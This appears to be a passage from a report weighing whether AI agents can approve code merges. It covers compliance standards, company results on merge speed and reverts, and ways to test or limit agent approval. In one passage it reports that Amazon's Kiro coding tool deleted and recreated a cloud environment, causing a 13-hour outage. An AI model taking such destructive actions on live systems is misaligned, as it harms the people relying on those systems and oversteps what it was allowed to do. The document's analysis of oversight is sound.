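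Compliance software can also build in the older rule. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the forum of the compliance-software company Vanta, RK asks how to stop Vanta's pull request approvals test from flagging every automated merge as a failure. RK also asks whether anyone has passed a SOC 2 audit without human approvers, and what evidence the auditor wanted.

Financial reporting rules put the most explicit responsibility on individuals. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the US must certify that they are responsible for its internal controls and have evaluated them. Nobody expects them to have read the accounting software's code. The Act is a good precedent for holding people accountable for a system of checks, and it works partly because a knowingly false certification is a crime.

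Although the act doesn't mention code review, the auditing standards of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, list as risks both unauthorized program changes and staff access that breaks down the separation of duties. If a company's controls over program changes are effective and a program's automated calculation hasn't changed, the auditor may be able to save work by relying on earlier tests of that calculation. An auditor who distrusts an AI agent that approves changes may therefore do more testing or report a weakness in the company's controls. This gives firms a practical reason to keep people reviewing financial code, as Meta does by excluding it from RADAR.

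PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, has the most detailed rules on code. Under Requirement 6.2.3, firms must review custom software for vulnerabilities before release and correct any they find. A note to the requirement allows manual review, automated review or both. Requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only to manual review. The reviewer must know secure coding and must not have written the code, and management must approve the result before release. A firm that uses only automated review is therefore exempt from the rule requiring a second person.

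Requirement 6.5.1 separately requires documented approval by "authorized parties" before a change reaches production, as well as testing and a plan for recovering from failure. The standard doesn't explicitly allow software to be an authorized party, so it's unclear whether an agent can approve the change. A firm that handles card data should ask its assessor before relying on an agent's approval, or have a person approve the release.

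ISO 27001 is an information security management standard that firms can be certified against. Its control 8.32 requires changes to follow change-management procedures, which the firm writes itself. Control 5.3 requires the firm to separate conflicting duties. The firm chooses its controls by assessing its risks and has to justify leaving out any on the standard's list. An auditor could therefore accept agent approval for wording changes and reject it for permission code, if the firm has rated permission code as dangerous in its own risk assessment.

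The open-ended wording allows the SLSA approach, which requires two people at its highest level, but it also allows much weaker controls. A firm could define approval as "the agent found no problems" and follow that rule perfectly. The auditor still has to judge whether the control is suitable, but the standards don't set a minimum share of problems that a reviewer, human or AI, must catch.

### What firms have shown their auditors

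Intercom brought in its auditor, Schellman, before it expanded approval by agents. Intercom says it worked with Schellman to confirm that the automated reviews and the evidence they produce meet the requirements of several frameworks. These include SOC 2, ISO 27001, the US health-privacy law HIPAA, and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems.

The audit evidence for each change consists of the review comments, approval decision, test results and merge event. Intercom also labels every AI-approved pull request so that auditors can find them. It argues that auditors expect the same evidence whether a person or an AI approved the change. That seems right for showing that an approval happened, but people and agents fail in different ways, so auditors should also ask for the agent's test results and the history of its instructions.

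This account comes from Intercom, which doesn't say that Schellman has issued a report covering the new process. Intercom writes that it thinks AI-driven change management can meet the standards and that it wants "to help prove that". This suggests that the auditor's involvement was encouraging but hadn't settled the question.

Rewind involved its head of governance, risk and compliance from the start. The company prepared a document listing each relevant control, the mechanism meant to satisfy it and the evidence an auditor can request. One database query returns every pull request the bot approved in a quarter. An auditor can also read the bot's fixed rules and check that a given set of findings leads to the recorded verdict.

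Rewind treats its human merge rule as part of SOC 2 and labels it "CC8.1.2". SOC 2's criterion CC8.1 has no clause with that number, so the rule shouldn't be read as a requirement for every firm. Intercom describes some changes that Claude wrote and Intercom's approval system reviewed, approved and shipped, which Rewind's rule wouldn't allow. The two firms work under the same criterion but involve people at different points.

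Customers may also overestimate what an auditor's acceptance shows about the code. Suppose the auditor picks 25 agent-approved merges at random and finds a complete record for each. The true share of incomplete records could still be as high as 11%, by the same calculation used for a clean run of approvals. A complete record also shows only that the agent followed the procedure, and the agent could have done that while missing the same permission flaw in all 25 changes.

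### Rules that keep or restore human sign-off

Amazon reportedly moved in the other direction in March 2026, requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites the Financial Times, which had seen an internal email and a briefing note about recent outages. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents".

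Amazon's public statements don't confirm the rule. In TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off*, a spokesperson describes the meeting about the outages as a regular review of operations and doesn't mention sign-off. The headline says that senior engineers need approval, but the article describes them giving it. A copy of the Financial Times report posted on SoylentNews says that "more senior engineers" must sign off, which could mean anyone senior to the code's author. A senior executive probably announced some such rule to staff, but its exact terms are uncertain.

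The evidence that AI-written code caused the outages is also weak. Amazon's shop went down for nearly six hours that month, and the company blamed an erroneous code deployment, but the briefing note didn't specify which incidents it covered. In a separate December incident, engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make changes to a cloud service, and it deleted and recreated the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Reviewing a diff might not have prevented this, because the damage came from an action the tool took on a running system. Some engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, which Amazon disputed.

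The reported rule addresses the objection about unread code by giving each change a reviewer who should be able to understand and explain it. But it applies based on who wrote the change and whether they used AI, regardless of what the change could break. Once engineers use AI for nearly everything, a corrected typo needs the same scarce reviewer as a new payment system. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company revised its guidelines for engineers in November to emphasize results for customers over how much AI they use. This revision doesn't settle whether the March rule still applies.

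Help Net Security reports that organisations can't use Claude Ship if they use Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, have zero data retention or manage their own encryption keys. All three settings concern how Anthropic handles customers' data, so the restrictions probably aren't intended to promote human approval of merges.

HIPAA requires a healthcare organisation to have a contract, called a business associate agreement, with any supplier that handles patients' health information for it. Anthropic's agreement excludes beta features, which would include the approving agent. Beta status can't be the only reason for the exclusion, because Code Review is generally available and, according to Anthropic's documentation, isn't covered either. HIPAA's security rules require a named official to be responsible for security policies but don't specify who must approve a code change. Intercom lists HIPAA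 among the frameworks that its own approving agent is meant to satisfy.

A hospital's software team can still have Claude review a diff locally with the /code-review command. If the team also wants an agent to approve the change, it would need another system, either one whose supplier accepts the necessary contract or one that never receives patient information.

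## What happened to speed, reverts and defects

Firms that let agents approve changes mostly report that code merges sooner and that they revert no more of it than before. The table lists the main results. Each firm measured its own process, and Anthropic and Vercel also sell AI tools for developers, so none of this is independent research.

| Changes counted | Period | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
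| Vercel, everything in its largest shared repository | During its trial | Average merge time of 10.9 hours | 29 hours before |
| Vercel, low-risk changes | During its trial | No reverts among 671 changes that skipped review | 2 reverts among 513 that people chose to review |
| Intercom, backend code | Not stated | Revert rate of 0.53% for AI-written changes | 5.39% for human-written changes |
| Intercom, the whole company | Nine months | Downtime from breaking changes down 35% | The level before, with half as many deployments |
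| Customer.io, over 500 agent-approved changes | Three months | Median merge time of 33 minutes, no production incidents | Median of 3.5 hours before |
| Claude Code team, all merged changes | June to September 2026 | Reverted share down by more than 40% | June, when the team merged less than half as much |
| Rewind, agent-approved changes | Two weeks, the first in shadow mode | No reverts or incidents | No comparison group |

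The share of pull requests that agents approve varies widely. It is over 60% at Customer.io, 58% in Vercel's repository, around 40% at Rewind and just over 19% at Intercom. The mix of work explains some of the difference. North expects Rewind's share to fall as the bot moves beyond repositories full of one-line library updates. Vercel's 58% probably describes the period after its trial, because during the trial 57% of low-risk pull requests (671 of 1,184) skipped review, and the share of all pull requests must have been lower.

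### How much time firms save

Vercel's average is the most useful speed figure because it covers the whole repository, including risky changes that still wait for human review. Among low-risk changes, the median merge time was half an hour without review and 2.3 hours with it. At the 90th percentile, unreviewed changes merged 58.3 hours sooner than reviewed ones. Much of the fall in the average probably came from ending waits of several days rather than from saving an hour or two on a typical change.

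Vercel also reports that large, high-risk pull requests waited 9 hours for a first review, down from 24.7, as each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Vercel credits this rise to reviewers' extra time, but the share of high-risk changes that people approved with hardly a look fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%. The agent had also started posting a warning on every high-risk change, which may have prompted many of the security comments.

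Customer.io's sixfold speed-up is harder to interpret because it compares a 3.5-hour median for pull requests before the system existed with 33 minutes for only those the agent approved. Routine changes probably already took less than 3.5 hours. Bates also says high-risk changes now take about a day, longer than the old median, and considers this correct because they need more thought. Nobody outside the company can tell how much faster the average change became without a figure for all changes before and after.

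According to a summary of Ona's blog post, the company's median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and its lead time fell by 74%. Lead time is usually the time from writing a change to releasing it. The fall in lead time matters more, because a quick approval is little use if the change then waits somewhere else.

Counts of merged changes are a poor measure of how much more work gets done. At Vercel, weekly merged pull requests per active author rose from 2.6 to 3.8 after the switch, but some of that rise could come from people splitting their work into smaller pieces. Intercom's agent encourages this by refusing large pull requests.

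### Agents approve the safest changes

Intercom's tenfold difference in revert rates is the most striking result in the table, and other companies have repeated it. It compares AI-written code with human-written code, regardless of who approved it. Intercom describes the lower rate, 0.53%, as that of AI-written code approved "through our automated pipeline", but its own figures don't fit that description. Agents drive 93% of its pull requests and approve 19%, so even if every change an agent approved was also agent-driven, people approved about four-fifths of the agent-driven changes. If "AI-authored" and "agent-driven" mean the same thing, the 0.53% rate is mostly for AI-written code that a person approved.

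People and agents probably also write different kinds of changes. When agents write nearly everything, the changes people still write by hand are likely to include urgent repairs and problems the agents couldn't solve. Those would have a higher revert rate whoever reviewed them.

This selection effect was probably large in Vercel's trial. The repository's revert rate was 1.7% before the trial, while the rate for low-risk changes that people reviewed during the trial was 0.39%. Since people still reviewed these changes, most of the difference probably came from the classifier picking out safer ones. A firm that compared its agent-approved changes with its old overall average would credit the agent with the effect of this selection.

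Vercel avoided that mistake by comparing unreviewed low-risk changes with reviewed low-risk changes. But the reviewed changes, which it calls a control group, weren't chosen at random. Engineers could ask for a review whenever they wanted, and they may have asked more often when a change worried them. That would make the reviewed group riskier and the unreviewed group look better by comparison.

Two reverts are also too few to show much. If review made no difference to the revert rate, there would still be about a 19% chance that both fell in the reviewed group. If skipping review doubled the rate, the chance would be about 8%. The result is encouraging, because a large increase in reverts from skipping review would probably have shown up, but it can't rule out a modest one.

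The Claude Code team's figure covers all merged changes, whether or not a person approved them. A revert rate can also fall just because the mix of changes shifts. Suppose a team merges 400 small changes and 600 large ones, and reverts 0.5% of the small ones and 5% of the large ones. That is 32 reverts in 1,000 changes, or 3.2%. If it later merges 1,500 small changes and 500 large ones, and reverts each kind at the same rate as before, it has about 32 reverts in 2,000 changes, or 1.6%. Merges have doubled and the overall revert rate has halved, although neither kind of change has become safer.

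Nothing published shows how much of the team's improvement happened this way. Wang and colleagues give the relative fall in the share of merges that were reverted, but not the starting rate. If merges exactly doubled and that share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%.

The team was also improving its AI reviewer. @IT reports that after the team changed the rules for repeat reviews, the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share needing five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. About 59% of the code the reviewer had kept flagging in one overnight loop had been there since the first round, so the reviewer was finding old bugs a few at a time. Fixing that saves time and may also have reduced reverts, but it would have helped just as much if a person had approved every change.

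### What a revert rate leaves out

A defect leads to a revert only when somebody notices it and decides that undoing the change is the best response. Engineers often fix the code with another change instead, or switch off its feature flag, so a team that starts using more flags may revert less even if its code is no better. The Claude Code team puts most new behaviour behind flags. Some reverts also have nothing to do with defects, for example when a product manager decides against a feature.

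Rewind's follow-up may also have been too short to reveal some faults. Its results include one week in which its bot could approve changes, whereas the fault in the invented late-fee case went unnoticed for five months.

Security flaws are the biggest gap, because a product can work perfectly for its customers while exposing their data. paddo lists bugs that a second model found after Claude's review. In one, a control server on the user's own machine accepted commands from any web page, so a malicious site could stop the app. Another let a release go ahead with an empty source of passwords and keys, which left the old ones in use. Neither would have produced an error that made someone revert the change. In 45 of the 51 reviews, the second model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, although these reviews covered only a small number of changes.

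Downtime is closer to what customers care about. Intercom's fell by 35% while its deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds. But this happened during a nine-month drive to double the productivity of the whole engineering organisation, and Intercom doesn't separate the approving agent's contribution from the effect of other changes. The company says that most of its largest outages had nothing to do with changes to product code. Downtime also doesn't measure every kind of failure, since data can leak without an outage.

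### Incidents after agent-approved merges

Vercel, Customer.io and Rewind say they have traced no production incidents to agent-approved changes. Intercom had no reverts in a pilot of just over 100 agent-approved pull requests. Agents wrote, approved and shipped another 497 in the first four weeks of the wider rollout, but Intercom gives no separate count of reverts or incidents for those. Meta is the likely exception. The footnote about its experts examining incidents among RADAR-reviewed changes implies that there were some, but doesn't give a number.

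These claims depend on how thoroughly each firm looked for problems. Vercel matched every rollback during its trial to the pull request that triggered it. Rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and none came from a change the agent had approved. North says Rewind's system connects to its status page and incident reports, and automatically flags any report that refers to an AI-approved pull request. This works well when someone has declared an incident and identified the change behind it, but it can't flag a leak that nobody has discovered.

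Rewind's zero is also based on very few changes. The company merged about 40 pull requests a day, and its bot approved around 40% of them, so a working week of live approvals would be about 80 changes at most. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could still be nearly 4%. North reasonably calls the early numbers "directional".

Intercom argues instead that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused an outage in the past. This was bound to be true if a person used to approve every change. It is good evidence that human review lets serious defects through, but we can't infer from it whether an agent lets through fewer. Vercel's one incident-causing rollback has the same limitation, because the classifier sent all high-risk changes to people and left the agent with the easy ones.

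### Evidence from outside these firms

Merging agent-written code without a second person's review is now common in public repositories. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) counted 230 merged agent pull requests from 7 May to 5 June 2026, in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten GitHub stars. For 44.3% of them, no person other than the author had reviewed the change.

People reviewed 87.5% of merged pull requests from the coding agent Cursor, 78.3% of GitHub Copilot's, 41.7% of Devin's and 33.3% of Claude Code's. These rates are rough because there were only 38 pull requests per agent on average. They also depend on who uses each tool, since a developer working alone has no colleague to review the code.

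Amplifying's finding of a high merge rate and a low review rate does not establish its conclusion that agents merge their own work, because the developer who started the agent may have read the diff and merged it without filing a review. The count also excludes private repositories and does not measure defects. Duma and colleagues' larger count, described earlier, found human reviews on a much smaller share of agent-written pull requests, but it too measured recorded reviews and not what happened to the code afterwards.

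The worst figure on defects is a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, from an analysis of more than 10,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Bristowe, who works for the deployment software company Octopus Deploy, cites the figure in *Code review is theater now* and argues that firms should rely on automated checks in the deployment process instead of on reviewers.

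He also cites a 98% rise in merged pull requests. If both figures described the same teams over the same period, those teams' total incidents would have risen almost sevenfold, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the figures come from different groups, or firms have started recording smaller problems as incidents. The origin of the 98% figure is also unclear. Bristowe attributes it to the 2026 report from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, while Engineered Intelligence's *The Greenfield Privilege* attributes it to Faros.

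Other sources suggest a smaller effect or none. At Honeycomb, incidents rose roughly in proportion to merges, so the rate per change stayed about the same. A study by He and colleagues found that revert rates stayed flat at the business-software firm they studied while human review became less common. This result is the most relevant of these because the researchers weren't judging their own product and human review did fall. But the firm's AI use, automated review and workload all changed at the same time. According to Redwerk's *Claude Code Review*, DORA's 2025 report found that AI adoption increases both the amount of software teams deliver and the instability of their delivery.

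Nearly all this evidence is about AI-written code in general. A firm where agents write the code and overworked people approve it would count as a heavy AI user in the Faros data, and so would a firm with careful risk tiers and an agent that approves merges. The threefold rise in incidents, if real, could support either more human review or better automated checks.

### A random comparison

A firm could measure what human review adds by randomly choosing which low-tier changes get it. The agent reviews each change as usual. If it approves, a program randomly assigns the change either to merge immediately or to wait for a person, who can't see the agent's verdict. The two groups then contain the same kinds of change, apart from luck, so a difference in later defects would be due to the human review.

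The firm has to compare the groups as the program assigned them, even if an engineer asks for a review of a change in the first group. Moving that change to the second group would bring back the problem in Vercel's comparison, where the changes that worried people ended up among the reviewed ones. Authors also shouldn't learn the assignment until they have finished the change, because they might take more care if they know nobody else will read it. If an author closes and reopens a change, it should stay in its original group.

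To measure the outcome, the firm should count reverts, later repairs, disabled flags and incidents over several months. It should also have people audit changes from both groups without knowing which group each came from, because an audit can find flaws that haven't caused trouble yet.

The main difficulty is the number of changes. Let p₁ be the defect rate with human review and p₂ the rate without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

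n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If the revert rate is 0.4% with review, the rate in Vercel's low-risk group, and 0.8% without it, the firm needs about 5,800 changes per group to detect the difference. A repository with 300 low-tier changes a week would take about 39 weeks to fill both groups, and the firm would probably have replaced the model by then. If blind audits found defects in 1% of one group and 2% of the other, about 2,300 changes per group would be enough, but people would have to audit every one.

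The groups don't have to be the same size. A firm that didn't want to review half of its low-tier changes could send 10% of them to human reviewers. It would then need about 2,400 reviewed changes and 21,500 unreviewed ones to detect the same doubling in reverts. Collecting that many would take the smaller repository a year and a half, but a company that merges thousands of low-tier changes a day could finish in weeks.

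Firms can run trials like this in normal work. Meta randomly assigned extra reviewers in its trial on more than 15,000 high-risk changes. Vercel could have run one without adding reviews, because people were already choosing to review 43% of its low-risk changes. Having a program pick that 43% at random would have produced a fair comparison with the same effort.

The result would apply only to the tier in the trial, so even if human review had no benefit for text changes, that wouldn't justify dropping it for permission code. The trial also wouldn't show whether the agent is a better reviewer than a person, since the agent reviews both groups. To learn that, the firm would need a third group in which a person reviews the changes without the agent.

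### Who still understands the code

Reviews also teach people about the code, but none of the results in the table measure how that learning has changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) raises this issue in its headline. The Claude Code team replies that Claude can explain any part of the code on request. Its explanation describes the current code, while a colleague's memory or an old design document may be out of date. According to @IT, much of the team also works in open channels, where anyone can see what others are building and join the discussion.

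This is a reasonable answer for someone who knows what to ask. A new engineer who wants to know how the auto-updater works may well learn more from a fresh explanation than from skimming fifty diffs. But reviewers also learn things they wouldn't have known to ask about. An engineer who had reviewed the late-fee code might have seen a change to invoice dates and remembered that the fees depended on them. Code also often doesn't record why a team rejected the obvious approach, so Claude can explain the decision only if someone wrote the reasons down.

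In *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, the pseudonymous commentator claudenews (2026) accepts that many teams get by with partial understanding, but thinks that saying nobody needs more is a much bigger claim. If Claude both writes the code and explains it, the same mistaken assumption could appear in the code and the explanation, and claudenews sees no clear account of how the team would notice. Running the code or asking another company's model would catch some of these mistakes, but someone has to suspect the explanation first.

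Bristowe, who otherwise has little faith in code review, thinks losing it would hurt junior engineers most. They develop judgement by reading other people's code and getting comments on theirs. Claude can explain to them what a function does, but they learn what a senior colleague worries about when that colleague objects to their design.

Engineered Intelligence argues that the calls to abolish review come from new codebases "where nobody is teaching anybody anything" and from vendors selling a replacement. Its example is a talk by OpenAI's Ryan Lopopolo about a million-line codebase in which people wrote and reviewed none of the code, and looked at it only after merging, if at all. The criticism about vendors applies to Vercel, but the one about new codebases doesn't, because the repository in question is among the company's oldest and largest.

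Vercel partly answers this criticism by keeping human review optional. It says some teams use the voluntary reviews to work together and share knowledge. However, 70% of those reviews contained no comments, so the author learned nothing from them, and how much the reviewer learned depends on whether they read the code.

A firm could test whether engineers' understanding of the code is declining by planting a fault in a copy of the system every few months, asking the engineers who own that code to find it, and recording how long they take with and without AI help. A team that finds faults as fast as it did a year ago has lost little that matters in an emergency. If engineers become much slower whenever the AI is unavailable or wrong, the firm should bring back some human reviews in that part of the code, even if that code's revert rate looks fine.

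### The missing circuit breaker

InfoQ also reports that the Claude Code team says it doesn't yet have the circuit breaker mentioned earlier, which would tighten approval when reverts or incidents rise.

Vercel's trial had something similar, but its limits were loose. The company planned to end the trial if the revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times its 1.7% baseline), if rollbacks passed 7.2 a week, or if engineers turned against the system. With agents approving 58% of all changes, a tenfold rise in the revert rate of those changes, from 0.4% to 4%, would have raised the repository's overall rate to only about 3.8%, and the trial would have continued. Vercel also checked the unreviewed changes separately against a limit of 1%, which is a much better test.

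A useful circuit breaker would compare each tier with its own history, because a repository-wide average hides a change in the safest tier. It should also respond to findings from audits and isolation tests. A breaker that tracks only reverts and incidents wouldn't tighten approval after an agent merged a permission flaw that no customer had noticed.
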